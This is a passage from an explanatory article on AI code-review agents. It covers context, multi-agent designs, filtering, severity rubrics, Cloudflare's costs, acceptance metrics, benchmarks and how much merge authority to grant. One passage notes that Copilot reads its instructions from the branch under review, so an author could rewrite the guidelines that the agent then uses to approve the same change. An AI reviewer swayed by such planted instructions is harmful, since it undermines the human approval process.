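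Experiments on adding more context have had mixed results. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), adding neighbouring code and similar past changes raised one score by 3.76 percentage points when the model listed every issue it saw, but by only 1.16 points when it reported just the main issue. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), review quality fell steadily as the context grew from roughly what a GitHub notification email shows to what a reviewer sees with the whole repository open, even though the context was carefully selected. The paper also describes problems with less careful selection, where a program collects files and cuts them off at a fixed length. Test files took up 60–70% of the space in changes with many tests, and the cut left fragments of diff that were no longer valid code.

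How the model gets its context may explain part of the disagreement. *AACR-Bench* (2026) describes a failure in which a search by textual similarity fetched code with little bearing on the issue, so the model could reliably catch only problems visible in the diff alone. The paper favours agents that look things up as questions arise. Cloudflare's reviewers work this way. The system writes one patch file per changed file, and each specialist opens those it needs and may search the rest of the repository. It puts the merge request's description and discussion in one shared file, because copying them into seven prompts would multiply their cost by seven.

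Yang and colleagues found that even when agents had the whole repository available, their odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff. Such bugs made up 46.1% of the open-source tasks but only 22.8% of tasks from two large proprietary repositories, where detection fell by up to 25.5%. A company with a large private codebase should therefore expect an agent to catch fewer bugs than it does on public benchmarks. Some of the context a reviewer needs is also outside the repository. Cloudflare's reviewers, for example, can flag a changed interface but can't confirm that every system relying on it has been updated.

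Statements of intent, such as the pull request description, seem to help only a little. To test RovoDev's prompt, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues removed one part at a time and compared the tool's comments with 2,894 human comments on past changes. Removing the guidelines cut the share of comments within ten lines of a human one by five percentage points. Removing any one of the pull request text, the task description, the persona or the step-by-step instructions changed the results by only one to three points. The researchers found that the task descriptions were usually too general to help. The result may also reflect the measure, since a comment can be correct without matching one a colleague wrote.

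### One reviewer or several

Dividing a review among specialists keeps each prompt short, which helps because models follow long lists of rules less reliably. The specialists can also run at the same time and on different models. Cloudflare uses mid-priced models for code quality, security and performance, and a cheaper one for documentation, release files and the AGENTS.md check. A seventh specialist checks compliance with internal engineering rules.

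*When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compares a published system of 18 specialist agents, one for each aspect of code quality, with a single prompt that merged all 18 sets of instructions. Both used GPT-4o mini on the same 328 Java changes. The specialists used 47,222 tokens per change, about 29 times the merged prompt's 1,610. Model judges rated 55.8% of the merged prompt's comments fully accurate, compared with 48.6% of the specialists' comments.

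In a second pair of systems, where the agents could call analysis tools, the multi-agent version was fully accurate more often (74.9% against 63.6%), but the single agent's comments more often requested a concrete improvement (97.8% against 79.6%). The model was old and the judges were also models, so these percentages may not carry over to a current system, but the difference in token use is large enough to take seriously.

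Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 2026 models. They started from a standard prompt that limits the agent to important findings. Asking instead for a comprehensive list, ranked by severity, improved bug detection by up to 5.8% and cost 1.10 times as much. Using several agents improved it by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost. These results favour changing the prompt before adding agents. However, the score counts known bugs found near the top of the list and doesn't penalise false alarms, so a team that asks for a longer list needs a good way to shorten it before comments reach the author of the change.

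Huawei's system uses specialists more selectively. A parser first breaks the program into its parts and records features such as pointers, memory allocations and calls to other functions. Each specialised prompt runs only if the code matches its pattern, which pairs something risky with an operation on it. The pattern for null pointer errors, for instance, is a pointer and an operation that accesses the memory it points to.

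A selected prompt then works in stages, so the model may trace where a value comes from or which checks the code performs before it decides whether the flaw exists. For complicated flaws, the model judges separate statements as true or false, and ordinary code combines the answers. For integer overflow, the model judges whether the program uses the result in a sensitive place, such as an array index, and whether the code checks at least one of the inputs. iCodeReviewer reports a problem if the program uses the result in such a place and the code checks none of the inputs.

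Peng and colleagues tested the specialised prompts by replacing each with a plain question about whether the flaw exists. On 682 programs, about half with a known flaw, F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) fell from 63.98% to 47.17%. Nearly all the loss was in recall, the share of real flaws found, which dropped from 62.68% to 43.30%. Precision, the share of reported flaws that were real, stayed at about 75%.

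The researchers did not test the system with only the routing removed. Their comparison uses a general prompt that lists flaw types, but that prompt also lacks the specialised instructions, so it can't isolate the effect of routing. Their claim that routing reduces false positives is plausible but untested.

Routing can also fail to assign a reviewer to a change. In *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026), the routing rules selected no specialist for one of six faulty patches, so that patch went on to the tests without review. A fixed panel of reviewers caught all six faulty patches but also rejected two of six correct ones. Twelve patches are too few to compare the designs, but the unreviewed patch shows why a router needs a general reviewer as a fallback.

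### Removing duplicates and weak findings

Cloudflare's coordinator merges findings that two specialists both reported, moves misplaced ones to the right section and drops those it considers speculative, trivial or contrary to the team's conventions. If it is unsure, it checks the source code. Cloudflare uses its most capable models only for this job, and they account for about 52% of the system's model costs. Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings the coordinator drops or how many of those were real.

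RovoDev uses two filters instead of a coordinator. GPT-4o mini first checks whether each comment fits the change. ModernBERT, a small text classifier, then predicts whether a developer would act on the comment. Atlassian trained it on more than 50,000 earlier RovoDev comments, each labelled by whether the developer had resolved it.

In the removal tests, the first filter made almost no difference. The second raised the share of comments in the same place as a human comment by 20 percentage points, and the share that also made the same point by 15. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues recommend this kind of filter because of those gains, but another of their results is hard to reconcile with the recommendation. Comments that matched a human one made up 13% of the output before filtering and 4% after, while those that matched none fell from 86% to 40%. If all four figures are shares of the original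 output, the filters discarded about two-thirds of the matching comments and only about half of the rest.

A filter trained on past fixes may also learn to discard security comments, which developers at ByteDance acted on less often than comments about spelling. ByteDance's BitsAI-CR uses a detector built on its rules, followed by an LLM filter, and has a reported precision of 75%, according to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026).

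A second model can make the same mistakes as the first. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 agents, some explicitly told to attack the finding, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw. A single test run showed that the flaw did not exist.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) builds such a test into the filter. When a model rejects code and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions. If both pass the tests and produce the same outputs, it treats the objection as unfounded. The filter's reliability therefore depends on what the tests cover. If no test at the shop requests another customer's orders, the code will behave identically with and without the ownership check, and the filter will reject a correct finding. Current agents seldom run code on their own initiative. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did so in 9.7% of its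 turns and spent most of the others reading and searching.

### Assigning severity and posting

Each Cloudflare specialist labels its findings critical, warning or suggestion, and the coordinator decides the final severity. A rubric then converts the severities into an approval or a block, which a human reviewer can override. The system posts a structured review on the merge request and attaches comments to the relevant lines.

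Cloudflare states that its security reviewer had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4% (484 of 11,985), but its own table shows that the code quality reviewer rated 8.6% of its findings critical (6,460 of 74,898). Since a critical finding can block a merge, the team should sample those 6,460 to see how many deserved the rating.

The order of the findings also matters, because authors may stop reading. Models seem to rank findings well. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, when agents found the known bug, it was among their first three findings 89% of the time. A team could therefore post a handful of findings and collapse the rest without losing much.

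### Reviewing again after each commit

An author who fixes one problem and uploads a new commit expects a response to the fix. A review from scratch might give her a different set of complaints, since repeated runs on the same code produce different findings. Cloudflare therefore gives the coordinator its previous review and the status of every comment thread, along with these rules:

- If the author has fixed a problem, leave it out of the new review. The system closes the thread.
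- If she has not, report it again even if nothing has changed, which keeps the thread open.
- If a person has closed the thread, accept that unless the problem has become materially worse.
- If a developer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged", treat the finding as resolved. If the reply is "I disagree", read the reasons, then close the thread or argue back.

These rules prevent the agent from nagging, but they require a lot of trust in the author. As published, they make no exception for critical findings, so a developer could close a thread about SQL injection with two words. A stricter version could require a reply from someone other than the author when the finding is critical. The first rule is also weak because the coordinator has to judge whether a repair is complete. If the shop's developer passed the customer number to the database separately but still didn't check ownership, the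 injection thread should close and the ownership thread should stay open. Cloudflare doesn't report how often its coordinator gets such cases right.

### Timeouts and fallback models

A run has seven model sessions going at once, and any of them can stall. Cloudflare stops a specialist after five minutes, or ten for the code quality reviewer, which reads more files. It also ends any session that produces no output for 60 seconds, and stops all remaining specialists after 25 minutes. Large models sometimes think for so long that engineers assumed a working job had hung and cancelled it. Cloudflare reports that logging a message every 30 seconds to show that the model is still thinking almost eliminated these cancellations.

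If a provider is overloaded, the system switches to an older model of the same family, for example from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.6. After two minutes it sends a single request to see whether the first model has recovered. It doesn't switch when the login fails or the input is too long, because Cloudflare assumes another model would fail too. Engineers can also disable a whole provider from a central configuration, and running jobs pick up the change within five seconds.

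These measures keep merge requests moving, but a run may finish without results from every reviewer. If the security specialist timed out, the posted review should mention the timeout, or the author will take no security findings to mean a clean result. Fallback models also need to pass the same guideline tests as the models they replace.

### Volume and cost in the first month

From 10 March to 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 runs on 48,095 merge requests in 5,169 repositories. It produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per run. The median run took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and 99% of runs finished within 10 minutes 21 seconds. The average run cost $1.19, which follows from the costs of the three tiers:

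| Tier | Runs | Average cost per run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 24,529 | $0.20 | $4,906 |
| Lite | 27,558 | $0.67 | $18,464 |
| Full | 78,611 | $1.68 | $132,066 |
| All | 130,698 | $1.19 | $155,436 |

The last row divides the total cost by the total number of runs ($155,436 ÷ 130,698 = $1.19). The tier counts leave out 548 of the month's runs, too few to affect the result. The result is higher than the simple average of the three prices, $0.85, because full reviews made up 60% of the runs and 85% of the cost.

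A merge request costs more than a single run because each new commit can start another run. Cloudflare's figures show 131,246 runs across 48,095 merge requests, or 2.73 runs per merge request. At $1.19 per run, that comes to about $3.25 per merge request. A merge request that stayed in the full tier for the same number of runs would cost about $4.59.

The tiers save at most 29%, the difference between $1.68 and $1.19. The true saving is probably smaller, since a full review of a ten-line change would cost less than a full review of a large one. Caching also lowers the cost, because the provider had already processed 85.7% of the input and charges less for it. Other companies might pay more than Cloudflare. It runs the model for its documentation, release and AGENTS.md reviewers on its own platform and counts it as free. That model processed 11.7 billion input tokens in the month.

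A single agent is not necessarily cheaper. In tests by Yang and colleagues, one Claude Opus 5 agent at a high reasoning setting took 9.8 minutes and cost $2.97 per review, more than Cloudflare's average for a full set of specialists. The two reviewed different code, so the prices don't show which design is cheaper. The choice of model does affect both cost and performance. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna achieved 78% of Opus 5's detection performance at 21% of its cost.

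## Measuring whether the reviewer can be trusted

A review agent's logs record how fast it runs, what it costs and how many comments it posts. They don't record whether the comments are right or what the agent missed. Teams estimate that with several measures, each of which leaves something out:

| Measure | What the team counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Comments accepted | Replies or thumbs-up that agree with a comment | Comments nobody answered |
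| Threads resolved | Comment threads that somebody closed | Whether anyone repaired the code |
| Code changed afterwards | Comments followed by an edit to the flagged lines | Repairs made elsewhere, and the reason for the edit |
| Time to merge | Hours from opening a change to merging it | Whether the review was any good |
| Seeded defects caught | Known defects in a test set that the agent reports | Kinds of defect that nobody put in the set |
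| Escaped defects | Production faults traced to a reviewed change | Faults that nobody has noticed yet |

The rates for accepted comments, resolved threads and changed code are all shares of the comments the agent posted, so a problem it didn't report can't lower any of them. Suppose the invented shop's agent reviews the order download, reports the SQL injection and overlooks the missing ownership check. The developer agrees, fixes the query and closes the thread. All three rates are 100%, although the agent found only one of the two defects.

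GitHub tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to Copilot's comments and whether developers resolve the flagged issues before merging. It also tests Copilot on code with known issues. Of these checks, only the tests can reveal an issue Copilot missed, but GitHub doesn't publish their scores. It reports that a more advanced reasoning model raised positive feedback by 6% and made reviews 16% slower.

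### Replies to CodeRabbit

CodeRabbit's comments on open-source projects are public, as are the developers' answers. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 332,693 of these comments from 239 repositories, covering September 2023 to September 2025, and kept the 31,073 that a developer had answered. They labelled 297 of these by hand and had GPT-5.1 label the rest. The model's labels agreed fairly well with the human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement).

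Developers accepted 36.4% of the answered comments, took 7.3% to a colleague for discussion and rejected 56.3%. The 17,500 rejections had these reasons:

| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 43.3% | CodeRabbit warned that a page would keep loading forever, but the server decides when to stop |
| Deliberate trade-off | 23.7% | It asked for error handling in a prototype |
| Developer's preference | 18.3% | It offered to condense test code that the developer found readable |
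| Out of scope | 10.0% | It questioned the styling method in a change that only reorganised one component |
| Redundant | 4.7% | It raised a library problem that already had a ticket |

Lin and colleagues attribute 43.4% of the false positives to the agent misreading the code under review and another 43.0% to it misunderstanding the wider system. Only 10.3% arose because the agent could not see code in another file. The acceptance rate did improve by about half a percentage point a month.

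The 56.3% probably overstates outright rejection. The labelling instructions required GPT-5.1 to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer accepted the suggestion or called in a colleague, so a developer who only asked CodeRabbit a question could count as rejecting its comment. The 91% of comments that drew no reply leave a larger gap, since some developers fix the code without replying and others ignore the comment. The overall acceptance rate would be 3.4% (11,297 ÷ 332,693) if developers accepted none of the unanswered comments, and 94% if they accepted all of them.

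A team can also raise its acceptance rate by discarding comments, including worthwhile ones. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject. The best model caught 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of the comments it flagged were ones that developers had rejected. For 1,000 comments with the study's overall mix, 563 rejected and 437 not, a filter with those rates would remove about 720. Developers had accepted or thought worth discussing about 230 of these, which is more than half of the 437. Among the 280 comments left, the share that developers did not reject would still rise from 44% to 74%.

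### Closed threads on GitHub

Closing a thread takes one click, so thread status provides data on many more comments than replies do. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three agents in 341 Python repositories and counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its thread resolved. The resolution rates were 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

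Copilot is not necessarily the best reviewer of the three, because its resolved comments were of a different kind. Only 18% of them concerned functional defects, meaning missing or incorrect behaviour, compared with 88% for Cursor and 89% for Codex. Copilot's more often concerned documentation or alternative ways to write the code, and a sentence in the documentation is quicker and less contentious to fix than a logic error. Convenience also matters, since developers acted on 75.5% of comments that came with a ready-made code edit and 64.6% of those without one.

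Developers sometimes accept a comment without closing its thread, so an open thread does not necessarily mean that they disagreed. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in threads that had stayed open. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment. In 112 the developer defended the code as intentional, and in 67 the agent was wrong. A closed thread does not always mean that the developer accepted the comment either, since agents themselves had closed about 1,600 threads.

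### Atlassian's year with RovoDev

Atlassian ran its automated reviewer, RovoDev, for a year in over 1,900 repositories, where it posted over 54,000 comments. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues count a comment as resolved if developers settle the issue by changing the flagged lines in the next commit. By this measure, developers resolved 38.7% of RovoDev's comments and 44.45% of human reviewers' comments, though both figures come from a single week in July 2025. RovoDev's last filter selects comments that it predicts developers will resolve, so RovoDev's rate is partly a test of that filter.

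In the study's best-known results, changes with a RovoDev comment had a median cycle time of 14.35 hours, 30.8% shorter than the 20.73 hours for changes without one. They also had 35.6% fewer human comments, with an average of 2.87 compared with 4.45. Each group contained about 43,000 changes from the same repositories and months.

However, nobody assigned the changes to the two groups at random. A change's contents affect both whether RovoDev comments on it and how long it takes to merge. For example, RovoDev might not comment on a one-line configuration edit that then waits two days for another team's approval. To check for this bias, the researchers also analysed weekly figures from 52 weeks before the tool's general release to 24 weeks after it, and found statistically significant falls in both cycle time and human comments. That analysis doesn't depend on which changes RovoDev commented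 on, but it would also include the effects of anything else that changed at Atlassian around the release. The 30.8% and 35.6% figures come from the comparison between groups, and I would be wary of treating them as the effect of the tool.

The fall in human comments is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that RovoDev saved people work or that they looked less closely once a machine had commented. In a separate test on past changes, only 7% of pull requests received a RovoDev comment that matched a human one in both place and meaning. RovoDev therefore seldom makes the point a colleague would have made, so people probably didn't comment less only because it had already made their points. A count of escaped defects could help separate the two explanations, but Tantithamthavorn and colleagues don't report one.

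### Why the rates cannot be ranked

At the appliance maker Beko, developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, a position paper by Mamdouh Alenezi. That is nearly twice RovoDev's rate, but the two numbers don't measure the same thing:

| Tool | Rate | What counts as success | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 36.4% | The developer's reply accepts the comment | Comments with a reply |
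| Copilot | 72.9% | Somebody marks the thread resolved | All its comments in the sample |
| RovoDev | 38.7% | An edit to the flagged lines settles the issue | Comments from one week |
| Beko's tool | 73.8% | The comment is resolved | Automated comments |

One tool could produce all of these rates. Suppose the shop's agent posts 100 comments in a month. Developers answer 12 and accept five of those 12, edit the flagged lines after 39 comments, and close 74 threads. The agent scores 42% if the shop measures the share of answered comments that were accepted, 39% if it measures edits, and 74% if it measures closed threads.

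Local practices also affect the rates. A company that requires developers to close every thread before merging will have a resolution rate near 100%, however useful the comments are. Every comment also takes time to read and answer, so merging can slow down even when the resolution rate is high. These rates are most useful for tracking one tool over time, in one organisation and under one definition.

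### A closed thread with the defect still in it

Alenezi gives an example of how a thread can look resolved while the defect remains. A function called `parse_quantity` should reject zero and negative numbers, but a reviewer notices that it accepts -3. The code then goes through four more versions:

| Version | What the developer did | Commented line changed? | Rejects -3? | Defect gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
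| 0 | Submitted the original code | No | No | No |
| 1 | Reformatted the line | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Added a check that rejects negative numbers but accepts zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Moved the check to a helper function that also rejects zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Edited the helper, which now accepts zero again | Yes | Yes | No |

A tool that treats a changed line as a fix would mark the problem as resolved from version 1 onwards. Retesting the reviewer's example would give the wrong answer for versions 2 and 4. In version 4, the developer doesn't change the function that the reviewer commented on.

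Alenezi tested such shortcuts on 441 review concerns in synthetic histories he built from small Python programs with 12 types of defect. A rule that marked a concern resolved once the commented lines had changed was wrong in 460 of the 631 cases (72.9%) where the defect was still present. (The match with Copilot's resolution rate is a coincidence.) The percentage depends on how many cosmetic edits and partial repairs he wrote into the histories, so it doesn't estimate how often a defect remains after a GitHub thread is closed. He proposes a study of real histories, which nobody has yet run.

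His remedy, REVAL, attaches executable checks to each concern and reruns them whenever the code they depend on changes. When the reviewer's example was the only check, REVAL still marked 37% of the remaining defects as resolved. With three checks the figure fell to 11%, and with five to 3%. A team can get much of this benefit without a new tool. When the agent reports something critical, the developer can add tests for the neighbouring cases, such as zero, to the suite that CI already runs. Those tests will then fail if a later edit brings the defect back.

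### Benchmarks with known defects

A benchmark starts from problems that somebody has already identified, so it can count what an agent misses. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, built one called c-CRAB that judges a review by running code:

1. The researchers turn a human reviewer's comment on a past pull request into a test that fails on the original code.
2. The review agent reads the same pull request and writes its comments.
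3. A separate coding agent revises the code according to those comments.
4. If the revised code passes the test, the review counts as having found the problem.

In one case, a reviewer pointed out that a function for checking keyboard layouts would crash on the input `[1]`. Codex described the same flaw in different words. Its comment scored zero on BLEU-4, a standard measure of shared wording, but led to code that passed the test.

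Execution is stricter than comparing text, but it has its own bias. In another case, a reviewer wanted a database field with a 200-character limit replaced by `TextField`, which has no limit. Claude Code identified the limit and suggested raising it to 400. That suggestion reasonably failed the test, but the test looks for `TextField` in the source code, so it would also fail a different repair that removed the limit. The score also depends on the coding agent in step 3, which may misapply good advice.

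Together, the four tools in the study (PR-Agent, Devin Review, Claude Code and Codex) solved only about 40% of the c-CRAB tasks. The agents often raised different issues from the human reviewers, and c-CRAB gives no credit for a valid issue that the human reviewer didn't raise. In SWE-Review, another benchmark that runs code, an agent writes a fix, the reviewer criticises it, and the agent revises it. The score is the share of issues that end up resolved. This process is close to how teams use these tools, but a strong coding agent can raise the score of a mediocre reviewer.

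Two newer benchmarks, *CR-Bench* (2026) and its successor *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), use defects that got past review. *CR-Bench-v2* traces 584 bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them. The best systems detected about a third of the bugs, and Google's commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, detected 8.1%. Detections were judged by three LLMs rather than by running code. Both benchmarks also score the share of comments that a developer could act on, because agents tend to trade precision against recall.

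For security flaws, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports recall between 32.5% and 78.1% for eight agents, on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in nine projects written in C, C++ and Rust. Even combined, the eight agents missed 23 of the vulnerabilities. Each agent ran only once per task, and the benchmark doesn't measure precision, so an agent that flagged almost everything could score well. Some models' training data may also have included these vulnerabilities. Four of the five models the researchers could check did worse on vulnerabilities fixed after their training data ended, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

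### An acceptance test with 40 seeded defects

These scores don't show how well an agent will review the shop's own code, and Yang and colleagues found that detection drops in private repositories. The shop can build its own test with the method used in *CR-Bench-v2*, by taking bugs that reached production, finding the change that introduced each one, and having the agent review that change in its original form. The shop can also plant defects of kinds it fears but hasn't yet had, such as a missing ownership check.

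Suppose the test contains 40 seeded defects, one in each of 40 changes. The agent posts 60 comments, and 24 of them each identify a different seeded defect.

| Figure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 24 ÷ 60 | 40% | 29% to 53% |
| Recall | 24 ÷ 40 | 60% | 45% to 74% |

The intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula for proportions, give the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. They are wide enough that the agent may miss a quarter of such defects or more than half. Another agent that found 28 of the same 40 would not be clearly better, since the four extra finds could be luck. With 160 defects and the same recall, the interval would shrink to between 52% and 67%.

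The intervals account only for chance, and the precision figure has two further problems. The first is that it can make the agent look worse than it is, because some of the 36 comments that match no seeded defect may report real problems that nobody knew about. An engineer has to read all 36 to find out. If nine are real, precision rises to 55% (33 ÷ 60).

The other problem makes the agent look better than it is, and it is usually larger. Precision falls when defects are rare, as in the example of Meta's incident model, but every change in this test contains a defect. Suppose that only one ordinary change in ten contains a defect, and that all 36 unmatched comments in the test were false alarms, or 0.9 per change. In 400 ordinary changes, the agent would still find 24 of 40 defects, but it would raise 360 false alarms, so its precision would be 6% (24 ÷ 384). A seeded test can therefore estimate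 recall if its defects resemble real ones, but precision has to be measured on ordinary changes.

### Before the reviewer may block a merge

Ordinary comments from an agent with these results should not block anything, because most of the blocks would probably be wrong. A team would normally let only critical findings block, so it needs to measure the precision of those findings separately. If 12 of the 60 comments were critical and ten of the 12 were real, the precision would be 83%, but with an interval from 55% to 95%, that estimate would be too uncertain to act on.

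The team should run the agent on ordinary changes with blocking switched off and record each finding that would have blocked a merge. An engineer who didn't write the change then judges whether the finding was real and serious enough to stop the merge. If 95 of 100 findings pass, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 89% to 98%. The team should choose the lowest acceptable pass rate before it sees the results, and compare that rate with the bottom of the interval.

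Collecting 100 such findings can take a long time. Cloudflare's security reviewer produced 484 critical findings on 48,095 merge requests, or about one per hundred. At that rate, an organisation with 500 changes a month would need about 20 months to collect 100. It can collect them sooner by running the reviewer on changes it has already merged.

High precision justifies blocking a change, but trusting a clean review requires a recall figure for each serious type of defect. Finding five out of five SQL injections is weak evidence, since the confidence interval for recall reaches down to 57%. An agent with 90% recall would find 29 out of 29 only about 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), so a perfect score on 29 is reasonable evidence that recall is above 90%.

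The team should also run the test several times, because an agent's findings vary between runs on the same code. Developers will learn to press "retry" if that can make a block disappear. The team needs to repeat the test whenever the model or the guidelines change, and to hide some of the defects from whoever writes the guidelines, who could otherwise tune the wording to the test. Once blocking is live, engineers can trace each production fault to the change that caused it, check what the agent wrote about that change, and add the faults it missed to the test set.

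## Deciding what the verdict may do and who must approve

Once a team knows how often its agent is right, it has to decide what the agent may do with its verdict. The team can give the agent one of five levels of authority, ranging from only leaving comments to merging changes itself.

| Level | What a wrong verdict costs | Who can undo it | Evidence to collect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | A few minutes of reading, or a missed defect that a colleague may still catch | The author, by ignoring the comment | Precision on ordinary changes |
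| Require an answer | A written reply to a false alarm before the author can merge | The author, by giving a reason | Precision at each severity |
| Block a merge | Correct code waits, and it may be an urgent repair | A named person, through a recorded override | Precision of the findings that would block, over repeated runs |
| Count as an approval | A defect gets through with one person fewer looking for it | Any reviewer before the merge, and only a revert after it | Recall for each serious kind of defect |
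| Merge | A defect joins the main branch and may reach customers | Whoever can revert the change or roll back the release | Recall, plus reverts and incidents among changes the agent would have merged |

A UK Ministry of Justice guide keeps Copilot at the first level. Developers decide whether each comment applies, then resolve it or reply with a justification where appropriate, and every pull request still goes through the existing approval process.

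A team can require developers to respond to review comments by turning on a GitHub setting that blocks a merge while any comment thread is open. Since August 2026, developers have been able to record why they are resolving a Copilot comment, according to GitHub's changelog entry *Copilot code review* (2026). A team can read these reasons to find out which guidelines cause false alarms before it lets any guideline block a merge.

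Wrong blocks are much easier to notice than wrong approvals. Developers complain when an agent blocks correct code, but nobody complains about an approved defect until it causes trouble, so a team can't rely on complaints to find out that the agent approves too much.

Settings that work well for comments may therefore be wrong for approvals. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes Copilot's cheapest tier, Lite, which runs four reviewers and posts a finding only if enough of them report it. This voting removes one reviewer's mistakes, but it can also remove a real bug that only one reviewer spotted. GitHub estimates that Lite catches 57% of issues at a median cost of $0.19 per review. Max, which GitHub designed as a final pass before merging, catches 67% at $7.90, so it still misses about a third. The middle tier, Balanced,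 had the highest share of comments that pointed to real issues, at 75%, so if every comment could block a merge, a quarter of them would do so wrongly.

Before letting an agent merge, a team should also look at what happened to similar changes after they merged. Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests from June to September while the share reverted fell by more than 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). The total number of reverts may still have risen, since doubling merges and cutting the share reverted by 40% would produce 20% more reverts (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Automated review was also only one layer of that team's process, so the figures don't isolate its effect.

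### Cloudflare's rubric on three reviews

Cloudflare gives its coordinator agent the power to approve a merge request on GitLab or block it. The coordinator follows this rubric:

| What the review found | Decision | Effect on GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only trivial suggestions | Approved | The system approves |
| Only suggestions | Approved with comments | The system approves |
| Some warnings, no production risk | Approved with comments | The system approves |
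| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Minor issues | The system withdraws its earlier approval, if it gave one |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production safety | Significant concerns | The system requests changes and blocks the merge |

Suppose the invented shop used this rubric for its order download. In one version of the change, the developer fixes the SQL injection and adds the ownership check. The agent reports only one warning, that the page will be slow for customers with thousands of orders because it loads a customer's whole history at once. The system approves the change and posts the warning, and the developer may merge without acting on it.

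In another version, the agent reports three related warnings: the page loads the whole history, the query has no time limit, and a failed download retries indefinitely. Each might be tolerable alone, but together they could let a few large customers tie up the database. The system withdraws any earlier approval but doesn't block the merge, so the change can still go in if the repository's rules require only a colleague's approval.

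The original version has the SQL injection, which is critical. The system blocks the merge even if it finds nothing else.

These outcomes depend on the model's judgement more than the table suggests. The rubric doesn't set how many warnings make a pattern, so two runs on the same code could end in different decisions. The severity label matters even more, because if the agent noticed the missing ownership check but called it a warning, the system could approve a change that exposes every customer's orders. To guard against this, the shop's guideline defines a missing ownership check as critical wherever a customer can reach the code.

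Cloudflare says it biased the rubric toward approval, so one warning in an otherwise clean merge request doesn't block the merge. That is reasonable if a colleague also reads the change, because the colleague can weigh the warning and a needless block would delay the work. It would be much riskier if the agent's approval replaced the colleague's. Cloudflare says its system isn't a replacement for human review, at least with today's models, and regularly struggles with architecture and timing-dependent bugs.

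### What 288 overrides can show

A human reviewer at Cloudflare can comment "break glass" on a merge request to force an approval, whatever the agents found. The system checks for this comment before it starts a review, so the override works even when the automated reviewer has a bug or the model provider is down. Engineers used it 288 times in the first month, on 0.6% of 48,095 merge requests, and Cloudflare calls this the metric it is proudest of.

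The low override rate is good evidence that the system seldom held up work badly enough for engineers to override it, but weak evidence that the blocks were correct, because most merge requests were probably never blocked and had nothing to override. The share of blocked merge requests that engineers forced through would be more useful, but Cloudflare doesn't publish the number of blocks.

Its other figures are consistent with a wide range of override rates. The reviewers produced 7,425 critical findings that month. If each one blocked a different merge request and every override lifted a block, engineers overrode 3.9% of the blocks (288 ÷ 7,425). But the system repeats unfixed findings in later runs, and one merge request can have several findings. If blocked merge requests averaged ten critical findings each, there would have been about 742 blocks, and engineers would have overridden 39%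 of them.

Engineers can also get past a wrong block without overriding it, either by making a needless edit because it is quicker than arguing or by replying "won't fix", which the coordinator accepts. But someone shipping an urgent repair may break glass without disagreeing with any finding. A team that wants to learn from its overrides should require a reason for each one and have an engineer check a sample of the blocks that nobody overrode. Even then, the team will learn nothing from the overrides about defects that the agent approved.

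### Which products can approve

The main products comment by default, but some can now also approve changes. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview of approvals on 1 September. Anthropic's *Code Review* only reports findings, but a separate product, described in Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, can approve changes and is in public beta.

| Product | Default behaviour | Can it supply a required approval? | Can it block a merge? |
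|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot code review | Posts comments and an assessment of whether the change is ready | Yes, after an administrator turns approvals on | Not by default |
| Anthropic's Code Review | Posts comments and a check whose result is always neutral | No | Only if the team writes its own CI check on the findings |
| Claude Approvals | Does nothing until the repository has a policy file | Yes, where the policy allows it | Yes, if the team makes its check a requirement |

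When OpenAI introduced code review in Codex in 2025, the tool posted its findings as comments in a GitHub review. GitHub doesn't count comment reviews toward required approvals.

Once an administrator enables Copilot's approval, it counts the same as a colleague's. GitHub cancels it when someone pushes new commits. Administrators can control approvals for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and limit them to certain file paths.

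Those path limits matter because Copilot reads its instructions from the branch under review. GitHub's documentation says this lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets an author rewrite the guidelines in the same change that Copilot then approves. A team that enables approvals should exclude the instruction files from the paths that Copilot may approve. Claude Approvals reads its policy from the default branch, so an edit to the policy has no effect until somebody merges it. But anyone who can merge a policy file can turn the product on, unless an owner of the organisation has turned it off, so the policy file needs a human owner too.

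For each path, a Claude Approvals policy sets the number of "seats", meaning people who must approve, and whether Claude may approve. If several rules match a change, the strictest applies. For example, if the shop requires two people for billing code and one for documentation, a change to both needs two.

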